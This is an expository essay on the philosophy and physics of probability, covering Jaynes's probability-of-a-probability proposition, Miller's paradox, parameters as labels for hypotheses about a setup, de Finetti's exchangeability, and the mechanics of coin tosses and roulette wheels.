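Jaynes's definition allows E to be any evidence, which is impossible if read literally. Let E be A itself. Then P(A | A_p A) is 1, so it cannot equal p unless p is 1. The only way to save the equation would be to assume that A and A_p are never true together, but then P(A | A_p) would be 0. The definition therefore works only for p = 0 and p = 1. If the robot learns that the penny has landed heads, it should not keep giving heads a probability of 1/2, even though A_0.5 is defined to make all other evidence irrelevant.

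E must therefore come from a restricted class of evidence. Excluding A and its negation is not enough, and neither is Skyrms's rule against evidence that logically settles the question. A report of heads from a witness who is right 99% of the time is logically compatible with both heads and tails, yet it raises the probability of heads on a fair toss from 0.5 to 0.99. If such reports are allowed as evidence, no toss has a resilient probability.

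Pearl imagines a bell hidden in the room that will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing about the bell does not make anyone less confident that the probability of heads is 1/2, although hearing it ring would show that the coin had landed heads. He concludes that the effects of an event should not count when we judge how firm its probability is. Its direct causes should count, and so should other possible causes of any effects we have observed. For example, if a rover found organic molecules on Mars, the possibility that meteorites had brought them would count when we judged how firm the probability of life there is.

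This rule handles the bell example, but it changes what stability means for Ann's probability of past life on Mars. A fossil would be an effect of that life, so the rule excludes the discovery that would move her probability furthest. The rule also depends on how finely we describe the causes. Pearl notes that if a model included the coin's exact position and motion, the coin's probability would swing between 0 and 1, and nobody could be confident of 1/2. He leaves such details out because people ordinarily can't learn them before the coin lands. De Finetti had likewise warned that a suitable choice of possible evidence can produce any distribution around the same probability.

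This objection succeeds against the definition as Jaynes wrote it. We can repair the definition by specifying which evidence E may include, much as Lewis's Principal Principle has to exclude inadmissible evidence. For a coin, the results of other tosses are a natural choice, and A_p then behaves as Jaynes wanted. For Mars there is no equally natural choice. Ann's value of 0.9 might stay the same after news about Martian volcanoes, but it would change if a fossil were found. Jaynes's comparison is still sound if we take it to mean that the penny's probability is stable against the facts people normally learn about pennies, while the probability for Mars is unstable against those they normally learn about Mars.

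The line between admissible and inadmissible evidence need not be sharp. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, writing about a principle similar to Lewis's, proposes a quantitative notion of admissibility based on Skyrms's work on resiliency.

### Miller's paradox

The definition of A_p resembles a rule known as Miller's principle, which says that the probability of A, given that the probability of A is p, is p. David Miller argued in 1966 that this harmless-looking rule leads to absurdity. Suppose the probability of tails is 0.3. The rule is meant to hold for any number, so we can replace p with "the probability of tails". The probability of heads, given that heads and tails are equally probable, is then the probability of tails, which is 0.3. But heads and tails can be equally probable only if each has probability 1/2, so the rule also gives 1/2. The same argument would show that every event has probability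 1/2.

The substitution is mistaken because "the probability of tails" stands for 0.3 in the actual case and for 0.5 in the supposed case where heads and tails are equally probable. The rule holds when p is a fixed number. Mackie (1966), in *Miller's so-called paradox of information*, was among the first to deny that Miller had found a genuine paradox, and Colin Howson and Graham Oddie returned to the question in 1979 under the same title. Jaynes's A_p avoids this mistake because its subscript is always a number, so A_0.3 and A_0.5 are different propositions and the meaning can't shift from one to the other during an argument.

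Miller's principle does cause trouble if both of its probabilities belong to the same person at the same time. Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, models someone who may be unsure of her own probabilities by letting them differ between possible worlds. He proves that she is guaranteed to satisfy the principle only if her probabilities are the same in every world she considers possible, which means she is certain what they are. If A_0.5 meant "my present probability for life on Mars is 1/2", Ann's density would be a single spike at 1/2, and her opinion about Mars would look as stable as her opinion about the penny.

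Jaynes's inner robot therefore cannot just be reporting the outer robot's present probability. It might instead be considering the probabilities that the outer robot would reach with more evidence, which can vary widely even if the robot knows its present opinion exactly. Frisch and Haddawy (2013), in *Probability as a Modal Operator*, hold that Miller's principle is justified for a person's own beliefs only if those beliefs change through learning. If Ann expects to be hypnotised tomorrow into giving past life on Mars a probability of 0.99, that is no reason for her to give it 0.99 today. On this reading, A_p also depends on which evidence the robot is assumed to receive, so the difficulty of restricting E returns.

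The principle is easiest to accept when the inner probability describes something outside the reasoner's mind. Frisch and Haddawy imagine a bag with two double-headed coins, three fair coins and five double-tailed ones. A coin drawn at random has a probability of 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 of landing heads. Here "p is 0.5" means that the coin is fair. The probability that the coin is fair and lands heads is 0.15, and the probability that it is fair is 0.3, so the probability of heads given that it is fair is 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5, as the principle requires.

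### Self-reference

A_p is a statement about a probability, and it then appears inside another probability. Porta Mana and colleagues call it a "metastatement", a statement about the reasoning rather than about the coin or planet. They warn that using metastatements this way can lead to self-reference, and so to paradoxes like "This proposition is false". For example, a proposition B might say that the robot gives B a probability below 1/2. If the robot does so, B is true, and the robot, knowing its own probabilities, should give it 1. If the robot gives B 1/2 or more, B is false and the robot should give it 0, so no probability for B is right.

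But B has to refer to itself, unlike "there was once life on Mars." Keeping the levels apart prevents the paradox. A must be about the world, A_p may be about the probability of A, and a statement about the density for A_p would belong to a third level. Halpern's logic allows probabilities to be nested to any depth, because it defines the truth of each statement by the shorter statements inside it, and no statement can be inside itself. The self-reference objection therefore shows that A_p needs rules for its use, but doesn't show that A_p is inconsistent.

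Being careless about levels can still cause mistakes. Porta Mana and colleagues blame this for some odd conclusions in a paper by Friedman and Shimony, who treated a statement about a quantity's expected value as ordinary evidence. An expected value is an average weighted by probabilities, so the statement was about somebody's probabilities.

### Is A_p only the parameter under another name?

For coins, A_p is equivalent to a statement statisticians already use, "the parameter equals p". Both make the probability of heads p whatever the other tosses show. Both have a density whose mean is the probability of heads, and Bayes's theorem updates the two densities in the same way. Later in the chapter, Jaynes uses the density for A_p to derive Laplace's rule of succession, and the calculation is the usual one with a uniform prior.

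Kyburg argues more generally that a probability over probabilities can always be rewritten as a single joint distribution over pairs, each consisting of a value of p and a possible state of the world. He thinks the two-level version offers no conceptual advantage, though it might occasionally save some calculation. Frisch and Haddawy reply that the rewriting assumes Miller's principle, which does not hold for every kind of higher-order probability. Their reply doesn't defend A_p against Kyburg's argument, because Jaynes's definition of A_p includes the principle.

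Pearl argues that a separate density over p is unnecessary. Anyone with a model of how the star player, the field and the bonus affect the match can already calculate how much each piece of news would change the probability of a win. Likewise, Ann's probabilities for life on Mars with and without the lakes determine how much news of the lakes would change her opinion. Jaynes was right that ordinary probability theory can represent the difference between the penny and Mars, but these probabilities represent it without a density over p.

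A_p lets us talk about stability when nobody has written down a model of the coin or the planet. It extends the idea of a parameter to a single proposition, which de Finetti's theorem cannot do. But A_p gives no grounds for the number it assigns. Porta Mana and colleagues compare "the probabilities of heads and tails are 1 and 0" with "either a skilled tosser who likes heads or someone with a two-headed coin made the toss". Both lead to the same prediction, but only the second explains it. They quote Molière's doctor and his dormitive virtue against the first kind of statement, which includes Jaynes's A_p. Jaynes made a similar complaint about propensities.

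They also point out that Jaynes's ideas do not need A_p, because a hypothesis about the setup can serve the same purpose. If Ann learned only that A_0.9 was true, she would know how confident to be about life on Mars, but not whether the reason was lakes, volcanoes or something else. She also could not tell which later discoveries should change her mind.

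## The parameter as a label for hypotheses about the setup

A remark by Jaynes points to a way of doing without A_p. In "Monkeys, Kangaroos, and N", a 1986 paper that he later revised, he wrote that "it is simply convenient to index our hypotheses by parameters" equal to the probabilities that follow from those hypotheses. He added that he was not introducing a probability of a probability, and that a restatement that ruled out this misunderstanding would have been clumsy and tedious.

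Ann could label each hypothesis about the contents of a ten-ball urn with any name, such as a friend's. Labeling the hypothesis of seven red balls "0.7" is more convenient, because the label is also the plausibility of drawing red if that hypothesis is true.

Porta Mana and colleagues extended this idea to coins and other setups in two papers from 2006 and 2007. They trace it to Laplace and find much the same view in a 1996 paper by Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier. They use the term "circumstances" instead of Laplace's "causes" because the hypotheses need not be about causes.

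### One toss by one of four people

Porta Mana and colleagues start with a single coin toss. Ann has not seen the result, but she knows that one of four people tossed the coin: Cecily, Algernon, Gwendolen or Jack. Cecily is a magician who can make a coin land heads and always likes to. Algernon carries a two-headed coin, which he swaps in whenever someone asks him to toss. Gwendolen has no special skill, and Ann knows nothing about Jack. She considers the four equally plausible as the tosser.

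| Tosser | Plausibility before the toss | Plausibility of heads with this tosser | Plausibility after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecily | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Algernon | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Gwendolen | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Jack | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The plausibility of heads is the average of the third column, (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 3/4. The last column comes from Bayes's theorem. Cecily's entry, for example, is (1/4 × 1) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3.

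If Ann cares only about the coin, she can treat Cecily and Algernon as one hypothesis, "Cecily or Algernon tossed it", and Gwendolen and Jack as another. The plausibility of heads, given that Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin, is

[P(Cecily) × 1 + P(Algernon) × 1] ÷ [P(Cecily) + P(Algernon)] = 1.

The answer would be 1 however plausible each of them was, because an average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights. The grouping therefore joins only hypotheses that give heads the same plausibility. If Ann joined Cecily and Gwendolen instead, the plausibility of heads for the pair would be 3/4 if they were equally plausible and 5/8 if Gwendolen were three times as plausible as Cecily, so no single number could label the pair.

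Ann now has two hypotheses with different values of p, 1 and 1/2, and can use the values as names for them. "p is 1" is short for "Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin", and "p is 1/2" is short for "Gwendolen or Jack tossed the coin". Her distribution over p puts 1/2 on each value. After she sees heads, her probability that Cecily or Algernon tossed the coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This is the usual calculation for a parameter with a prior, but the prior is about who tossed the coin.

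Cecily and Algernon were equally plausible before the coin landed heads, and they still are. They would remain so however many more heads the same person tossed. To find out which of them it was, Ann would have to look at the coin, which would give her information that no value of p contains.

Gwendolen and Jack are in the other group for different reasons. Ann gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Gwendolen's toss because she knows Gwendolen tosses in the ordinary way, and on Jack's toss because she knows nothing about him. It would be strange to say that Jack's tossing the coin causes it to land heads half the time.

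The grouping also depends on which outcomes Ann cares about. In another of the paper's examples, a box holds balls that are each marked with a letter and a number. Pressing one button makes the machinery draw a ball, display its letter and put it back. Another button does the same for the number. Suppose the box holds four balls. If they are a1, a1, b1 and b2, a 1 has plausibility 3/4 and an "a" has plausibility 1/2. The same is true of a1, a2, b1 and b1, so these two contents share a label. With a1, a1, a2 and b1, a 1 and an "a" both have plausibility 3/4. Someone who will press only the number button can group all three contents together, but someone who will press both has to separate the third.

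### Four conditions for repeated tosses

A circumstance has to meet few requirements for a single toss. For repeated tosses of the same coin, Porta Mana and colleagues require the circumstances to meet four conditions. Let C_j denote the jth circumstance.

Exactly one circumstance holds, so P(C_i and C_j) = 0 when i and j differ, and the plausibilities P(C_j) add up to 1. Learning that a toss is taking place, without learning its result, must also not change these plausibilities.

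A circumstance screens off the other tosses. If Ann knew which circumstance held on a toss, nothing she learned about other tosses would change the plausibility of heads on that one:

P(heads on toss t | C_j and any information about other tosses) = P(heads on toss t | C_j).

A circumstance gives heads the same plausibility on every toss:

P(heads on toss t | C_j) = p_j for every t.

The same circumstance holds throughout. If Algernon makes the third toss, he makes all of them:

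P(C_j on toss s | C_j on toss t) = 1 for every s and t.

Ann can learn from the tosses because the same person makes them all. If someone instead drew lots before each toss to decide which of the four should make it, a head on the first toss would be evidence about who made that toss, but not about the outcome of the second.

Textbooks describe tosses with a known p as independent and identically distributed. On this account, both terms describe what Ann judges she would believe if she knew the circumstance. "Independent" means that the results of other tosses would not change how plausible she finds heads on a given toss, and "identically distributed" means that she would find heads equally plausible on every toss.

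The conditions do not require an endless series. If Ann knows that someone will toss a coin only three times, a follower of de Finetti could add imaginary tosses. Porta Mana and colleagues consider this inconsistent, because Ann's knowledge of the limit is part of the information she reasons from. This objection is too strict, since people often set aside something they know to ask what would follow without it. But Porta Mana and colleagues are right that Ann would then be reasoning from different information, and she doesn't need to if her uncertainty is about the coin or the tosser.

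### What goes wrong with Jack

"Jack is tossing" was an acceptable circumstance for one toss, but Porta Mana and colleagues point out that it fails when the same person keeps tossing. Ann does not know whether Jack is a trickster, so his results would teach her about his skills. Suppose she considers it equally plausible that he always gets heads, always gets tails, or tosses in the ordinary way. Even if she knew for certain that Jack was tossing, a first head would rule out "always tails" and make "always heads" twice as plausible as "ordinary". The plausibility of a second head would then be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, compared with 1/2 for the first, so "Jack is tossing" does not screen off the other tosses.

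One remedy is to drop Jack, if Ann has some reason to rule him out. The other three are then equally plausible, and heads on the first toss has plausibility

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

After one head, the group containing Cecily and Algernon has plausibility (2/3) ÷ (5/6) = 4/5. The plausibility of a second head is therefore

4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

If Ann cannot rule Jack out, she has to split him into finer hypotheses. Each of the three kinds of Jack she had in mind gets a plausibility of 1/12. "Jack who always gets heads" joins Cecily and Algernon, raising their group's plausibility to 7/12. "Ordinary Jack" joins Gwendolen in a group with 1/3, and "Jack who always gets tails" forms a third group with 1/12. The plausibility that the first toss lands heads is still 7/12 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 3/4. After one head, a second has a plausibility of 8/9, or about 0.89. If Ann had wrongly treated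 Jack as a single hypothesis with a fixed value of 1/2, she would have said 5/6, or about 0.83.

Splitting Jack makes no difference to the first toss, because only the average matters there. The mistake would appear only when Ann began to learn from the results.

### Exchangeability as a result

The conditions are enough to derive the usual formula, by the same steps that a propensity theorist takes with the Principal Principle. Because the circumstance stays the same and screens off the other tosses, the plausibilities for the separate tosses multiply. Ann doesn't know which circumstance holds, so she averages the products. The plausibility of a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is therefore

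the sum over j of P(C_j) p_j^k (1−p_j)^(n−k).

Circumstances with the same value contribute identical terms, so Ann can add up their plausibilities. If w(p) is the total plausibility of all the circumstances that share the value p, the sum becomes

the sum over p of w(p) p^k (1−p)^(n−k).

The order of the results does not affect a sequence's plausibility. With Jack excluded, for instance, w is 2/3 at p = 1 and 1/3 at p = 1/2, so HHT, HTH and THH each have a plausibility of 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24. Ann's opinions are exchangeable as a consequence of her hypotheses about the tosser, not because she began by judging that order was irrelevant.

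This account differs from the propensity theorist's derivation in where the values of p_j come from. The hypothesis may be that Algernon has a two-headed coin, and if so, Ann needs no principle about chance to conclude that the coin will land heads.

De Finetti knew that people usually have reasons for treating trials alike, but he left those reasons out of the mathematics. In "Foresight", he wrote that the analogy between trials is "not at all essential" and matters only by influencing a person's judgement. Porta Mana and colleagues object that scientists often care most about those reasons and want to apply probability theory to them too. They grant that I. J. Good's objection has a point, but think that people who judge trials exchangeable can have an ordinary fact in mind, such as that the coin is the same throughout, and need not be thinking of a physical probability.

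### The same numbers as de Finetti's

If the series can continue forever, w must be de Finetti's mixing distribution. Ann's opinions are exchangeable for any number of tosses, so by his theorem only one distribution over p can reproduce them, and w does. If the grouped circumstances form a continuum, a density replaces the weights and an integral replaces the sum.

The match works in both directions. Suppose Ben has never thought about tossers but gives n heads in a row a probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × (1/2)^n for every n. The theorem converts his opinions into weights of 2/3 on p = 1 and 1/3 on p = 1/2. If Ben later thinks of circumstances that meet the four conditions and keeps his opinions about the tosses, the circumstances that make heads certain must have a total plausibility of 2/3. Porta Mana and colleagues find it remarkable that this number is fixed before anyone has specified the hypotheses.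 Ben's opinions about the tosses fix only the total, which he could divide equally between Cecily and Algernon or give entirely to one of them.

The two distributions still differ in meaning. For de Finetti, the weight of 2/3 is part of a device for summarising opinions about tosses. For Ann, it is how plausible she finds it that Cecily or Algernon is tossing the coin, which someone could check by looking. Porta Mana and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to write down most exchangeable opinions toss by toss. De Finetti's followers therefore nearly always choose the mixing distribution first, even though they regard it as a device and the opinions about tosses as fundamental. Starting there is not awkward for someone who reads the distribution as opinions about circumstances.

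However, Ann could define the circumstances by how far the coin's centre of mass lies from its middle instead of by the tosser. If both analyses describe the same opinions about an endless series of tosses, they must give the same distribution over p. If they describe the same opinions about only one toss, the two distributions need only have the same average. Porta Mana and colleagues conclude that we can find a meaning for p but not a unique one. If Ann is thinking about tossers and Ben about the coin's shape, they can agree on every prediction and on the whole distribution over p, yet "p is 1" is about the tosser for her and the coin for him. A propensity theorist would say that they have the same quantity in mind and disagree only about what produces it.

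### What the hypotheses add to the predictions

De Finetti could accept nearly all of this. People can check who tossed the coin, so his methods allow bets on it. In an early essay that Porta Mana and colleagues quote, he compared the choice to estimating the area of a rectangular field. One person may estimate the area directly in hectares and another may estimate the two sides and multiply, and neither is more entitled to an opinion. For an ordinary coin or die, Porta Mana and colleagues themselves usually prefer to start from exchangeability, because they are not interested in how the tossing works.

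They prefer to speak of circumstances when the explanation matters as much as the prediction. In one of their examples, the physicists Rouyer and Menon measured the horizontal velocities of small solid particles kept in motion by an outside force. A velocity can take many values, so a whole distribution replaces the single number p, but the method is the same. If the particles lost no energy in collisions, and a few other things were true, the velocities should have followed a bell curve, but they did not. The hypothesis that collisions waste energy and the particles are spread unevenly implied a distribution very close to the observed one, so it became much more plausible. Rouyer and Menon then investigated that hypothesis further and found that it was wrong. Their predictions for the next particle could stay the same, but they had to look for another explanation.

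Some explanations of this kind appeal to a symmetry rather than a mechanism. In many collections of numerical data, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a regularity known as Benford's law. Someone with exchangeable opinions who had seen enough of the numbers would come to expect the same regularity in further numbers from the same collection. People still wanted to explain these odd proportions, and many of the proposed explanations rely on symmetries. One such symmetry is that the proportions should stay the same if we convert all the figures from miles to kilometres.

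According to Porta Mana and colleagues, Ann can even postpone thinking of the circumstances. She starts from a smooth distribution over p, tosses the coin many times, finds that it nearly always lands heads, and only then asks what might lead to that. She now needs to consider only hypotheses that make heads very plausible. People often reason this way, but it weakens the claim that the prior was about facts all along. Until Ann has thought of some hypotheses, the values of p don't label anything, and de Finetti's description of her distribution as a device seems accurate.

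### Values between 0 and 1

A two-headed coin clearly makes heads certain, but it is harder to see why a fixed fact about the setup should give heads a plausibility of 1/2 or 0.3 unless chance is involved.

Symmetry can account for some of these values. If Gwendolen tosses an ordinary coin, nothing Ann knows favours either side, so she says 1/2. Likewise, she gives red a plausibility of 0.3 on a ten-sided die with three red faces. But symmetry doesn't give 0.3 for heads on a bent coin, because there are no ten equal cases of which three are heads. Ann might say 0.3 because other coins of that shape have landed heads 30% of the time, but then the number comes from those tosses and not from the shape itself.

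Screening off makes the difficulty worse. If the coin's shape is a circumstance with the value 0.3, Ann should still say 0.3 after seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. Most people would instead conclude that they had been wrong about the shape's effect. In that case, the shape has the same defect as Jack, and Ann must split it into "this shape, with 0.3", "this shape, with 0.6" and so on. The difficulty goes away if these hypotheses differ in some further physical detail, such as the surface the coin lands on, but if they differ only in the number, they look very much like hypotheses about chance.

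Even "Gwendolen is tossing" screens off other results only for someone who is sure that Gwendolen can't control the toss. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that Gwendolen secretly knows how to get heads every time. Twenty heads in a row would then make Ann 99.9% sure of it. Porta Mana and colleagues allow for such doubts when they say that a circumstance should make other results "(practically)" unimportant, but a long enough run can make even a very small doubt important.

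The general answer from Porta Mana and colleagues is that probability theory does not have to supply these numbers. They compare it to logic, which determines what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept. The person judging has to decide how plausible heads is, given a circumstance. This is a fair reply to a demand for a formula, but it does not explain what would make 0.3 a sensible judgement.

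A better answer is that a plausibility of 0.3 could reflect Ann's ignorance of details that the circumstances leave out, together with what she knows about how those details usually vary. The coin's speed and spin might settle each result, but they change from toss to toss, so they cannot be part of a circumstance that has to stay the same throughout, as the coin's shape and the tosser's habits do. Whether coins really work this way depends on the physics of tossing.

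The account is compatible with propensities. Porta Mana and colleagues consider them an ugly concept, but admit that a hypothesis about a propensity can be a circumstance like any other. A propensity theorist can therefore accept the four conditions, the grouping and the formula, and say that the circumstances of interest are the chances.

### Is there always a hypothesis behind the opinion?

Porta Mana and colleagues' main belief is that a parameter like p can always stand for some suitable group of circumstances. For every exchangeable opinion about an endless series, one candidate is a circumstance such as "the proportion of heads will approach 0.7 in the long run", which would get the label 0.7. They suspect that this would satisfy the conditions, but they have no rigorous proof and find the question uninteresting. They add that de Finetti's followers could hardly object to the infinite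 series, since those followers rely on one themselves.

The candidate is uninteresting because it only summarizes the tosses that Ann wants to predict and doesn't describe the setup. Treating p as that summary is already one way to read de Finetti's theorem. Reading p as a label for circumstances is a separate interpretation only if the hypotheses are about something other than those tosses.

The Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, shows that there may be no unknown constant circumstance for p to label. If Ann knows that rule and the starting contents, she knows everything about the setup that could serve as a constant circumstance, yet her opinions about the draws are still exchangeable. Then p can label only the long-run proportion of red, which depends on draws not yet made. The main belief is therefore true, if at all, only in the sense its defenders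 find uninteresting.

The same urn raises a problem for a recent attempt to join the two readings. Costa (2025), in *From exchangeability to rational belief*, interprets de Finetti's theorem through Jaynes's view of probability as an extension of logic. By the theorem, someone who knows of no reason to care about the order of events will reason as if averaging over "latent causes". Costa recommends a uniform prior for someone who knows nothing else, because it has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it spreads plausibility as evenly as possible.

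Costa concedes that ignorance does not single out the uniform prior. A prior that is even over p is not even over the odds, p/(1−p), and other rules for expressing ignorance give other priors. The statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2). After seven successes in ten trials, the probability of another success is then 7.5/11, or 0.682, compared with 0.667 under the uniform prior. The choice of what to spread evenly can make a much larger difference. If Ann spread her opinion evenly over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, her opinions would also be exchangeable, but she would give heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, whatever the earlier tosses showed.

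The case for latent causes is also weaker than Costa suggests. He says that the reasoning assumes no causal model, but also that any exchangeable sequence implicitly assumes a hidden structure that generates it. De Finetti's theorem supports only the first statement. It provides a distribution over p, but draws from a Pólya urn are exchangeable even though no fixed p generates them. On Jaynes's reading, p labels actual hypotheses, which have to come from knowledge of the setup.

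### Caves and the quantum case

The physicist Carlton Caves criticised an idea similar to circumstances. He used the phrase "learning through a parameter" for cases where one result bears on another only through something that lies behind both. In *Unknown Quantum States*, Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) prove a quantum version of de Finetti's theorem, which, like the original, starts from exchangeable opinions. Anyone who relies on such theorems can ask why Ann needs to learn about anything hidden, when her opinions about the results already determine how each result should affect her next prediction.

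Porta Mana and colleagues reply that their account has no parameter to learn through, only plausibilities of ordinary propositions. De Finetti's mixing distribution also changes as results come in, but its changes only reflect Ann's new opinions about other results. When she updates the plausibilities of circumstances, she also changes her mind about something besides the results, such as who is tossing the coin. The reply works if Ann has such hypotheses and cares about them, but if she only wants to predict the next toss, the circumstances add nothing.

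Porta Mana and colleagues also point out that the quantum theorem fails if quantum mechanics is formulated with real numbers or quaternions instead of complex numbers. These versions do not describe our world, but they hold that rules of reasoning should apply to any consistent physical theory. This is a reason to want a more general method for quantum systems, but it does not affect coins, for which de Finetti's original theorem holds.

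Quantum physics does bring out the account's assumption that one of the hypotheses about the setup is true whether or not anyone checks. DeBrota and Love (2021), in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents*, describe a game in which Bob will roll one of three dice, which differ in colour and may differ in bias, and Alice wants to predict the number. If she is going to check the colour, she should average over the three possibilities, just as Ann averages over tossers. If nobody will check, they argue, the rules of coherent betting alone do not require her to use the same average. She also has to believe that the die has a colour whether or not anyone looks.

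A die already shows some face before anyone looks at it, and Algernon's coin either has two heads or doesn't before anyone checks. DeBrota and Love, however, favour an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which measurements do not reveal a property that was already there. Hypotheses about how someone prepared the quantum system can still be useful, because the preparation is an ordinary fact about the past. But even a complete description of the preparation may leave the plausibility of a result at 1/2, with no unknown details to explain why.

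## What the physics of tossing shows about p

People often treat a coin's probability of heads as a property of the coin, like its weight. Harald Cramér wrote in 1946 that we should regard the probabilities of a die's faces as "physical constants" of the die. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"*, a draft of chapter 10 of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1994) replied that a toss obeys ordinary mechanics. Cramér's statement is therefore a claim about physics, and Jaynes thought it was false.

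### One jar lid, four frequencies

While a coin is in the air, its angular momentum points in a fixed direction. Someone looking along that direction would see the same face throughout the flight, even if the coin seemed to tumble wildly. A tosser who gives the coin the right twist and catches it with the palm at right angles to that direction can therefore produce heads at will. Jaynes claimed that anyone could learn to do this with practice, and that uneven weight in the coin would make no difference.

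If the coin lands on a hard surface and bounces, the distribution of its weight does matter, but the effect depends on the toss. Jaynes tested this with a small pickle jar's metal lid, which is heavier on its closed side. He threw the lid about six feet into the air, let it fall on a linoleum floor, and counted the toss as heads if the inside ended up on top.

| How Jaynes tossed the lid | Tosses | Heads |
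|---|---|---|
| Heads uppermost throughout the flight | 100 | 99 |
| Tails uppermost throughout the flight | 50 | 0 |
| Spinning on its edge like a top | 100 | 0 |
| Turning end over end | 100 | 54 |

The lid's uneven weight determined every result when the lid spun on its edge, but had no clear effect when it turned end over end. Those tosses gave 54 heads in 100, which is unremarkable for a fair coin. Jaynes did all the tossing himself and knew what he hoped to see, but this hardly weakens the experiment, because he was trying to show that a tosser can control the result.

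Techdirt's *That Random Coin Toss?* describes an experiment in which 13 people each tossed a coin 300 times while trying to get heads. All of them got more heads than tails, seven by a statistically significant margin, and the best got 68% heads. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a coin-tossing machine, and Kestenbaum (2004) reports that a coin launched exactly the same way lands exactly the same way.

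A defender of Cramér could say that such methods are cheating and that a fair toss would reveal the coin's true probability. Jaynes answered that we can define a fair toss only as one that produces the right frequency, which makes the definition circular. He concluded that the frequency of heads depends on both the coin and the method of tossing. Popper had already attributed propensities to the whole arrangement, so the experiment refutes Cramér but not Popper's theory. It does show that a description such as "tossed by hand" can leave a lot unspecified.

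### Nineteen turns in half a second

Most people who toss a coin aren't trying to control it, and they get heads about half the time. Keller (1986), in *The Probability of Heads*, explains why. He considers a thin coin that starts flat with heads up, turns end over end without wobbling, and lands without bouncing, as it would in sand. If the coin leaves the hand at speed u, it stays in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At s revolutions per second, it therefore makes

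2us/g turns.

It lands heads if this number is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails otherwise.

Diaconis watched typical tosses under a stroboscope and found that the coin made about 38 revolutions per second. A coin that rises one foot leaves the hand at 8 feet per second and is in the air for half a second, so if it starts heads up, it makes 19 turns and lands heads. At 39 revolutions per second it would make 19.5 turns and land tails, and at 40 it would land heads again. At 38 revolutions per second, launching it at 8.2 feet per second would also change the result to tails.

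On a graph of speed against spin, the starting conditions for heads and tails form alternating curved stripes that get narrower as the speed increases. People can't flick a coin precisely enough to aim for one stripe. If every toss lasts half a second and the spin varies from toss to toss along a bell curve, the probability of heads depends on the average spin and how much the spin varies.

| Standard deviation of the spin (revolutions per second) | Probability of heads if the average is 38 | Probability of heads if the average is 39 |
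|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A tosser who could keep the standard deviation to 0.25 could get the side they wanted about 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, which is less than 3% of the average, the chance of heads is within half a percentage point of 50%.

Keller proves that, for any continuous spread of speeds and spins, the probability of heads approaches 1/2 as the whole spread shifts towards higher values. Mahadevan and Yong (2011) note in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* that his coin is exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin. The result comes from the stripes being narrow and equally wide, not from symmetry between heads and tails at the start, because the coin always starts heads up.

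### The method of arbitrary functions

Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes the starting conditions can be almost anything. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), Johannes von Kries laid its foundations at least ten years before the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who used a roulette wheel as his example.

Let the wheel have N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and let f be the probability density for the point where it stops. Poincaré assumed that f has no very steep slopes. If its slope never exceeds M, we can work out how far the wheel can be from fair. Measured in radians, each arc is 2π/N wide, so the density at a point in one arc differs by at most 2πM/N from the density at the matching point in the next. The probabilities of two neighbouring arcs therefore differ by at most M(2π/N)². Adding up the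 N/2 pairs gives a total difference between red and black of at most 2π²M/N, so

the probability of red is within π²M/N of 1/2.

A badly balanced wheel might be twice as likely as average to stop near one point and never stop at the opposite point, with the density varying between them as a smooth wave. The probability of red must then be within 0.044 of 1/2 if the wheel has 36 arcs, and within 0.0044 if it has 360.

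Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, stresses that the density must be fixed before the number of arcs is chosen. For any density with a limited slope, enough arcs will make red and black almost equally probable. But for any number of arcs, some density is "wiggly" enough to make red almost certain. A croupier who could aim at the red arcs would produce such a density. Real wheels have a fixed number of arcs, so the mathematician Eberhard Hopf let the speed increase instead. At higher speeds, a smaller change in speed moves the wheel from one arc to the next.

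The method can produce values other than 1/2. Keller extends his argument to any mechanical gambling device in which, at high starting speeds, the same fraction of every small region of starting conditions leads to a given outcome. That fraction is approximately the outcome's probability. If three of every ten narrow arcs on a wheel are red, the probability of red will be about 0.3 for almost any smooth spread of speeds.

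Thus the pattern of arcs is fixed and gives red a plausibility of 0.3 without appeal to chance. Ann's ignorance of the speed explains her uncertainty, as long as she is confident that nobody is aiming.

Jaynes gave a similar account of the coin. Twelve numbers describe its position, orientation and motion at the start of a toss. A person can control these only to within a certain region, which may contain many small areas that lead to heads and many that lead to tails. For a symmetrical coin, the two kinds take up almost equal shares of a large enough region, so almost any smooth probability density over the region gives heads a probability of about 1/2. For an unevenly weighted coin that can bounce, the shares may vary from one region to another. Jaynes said it would be an "utterly unprecedented new theorem of mechanics" if the shares were the same in every region, which would make the frequency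 of heads a property of the coin alone.

### The side that starts up

Real coins wobble, unlike the coin in Keller's model. In "Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss" (2007), Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated that wobbling makes a caught coin slightly more likely to land with the same side up as at the start.

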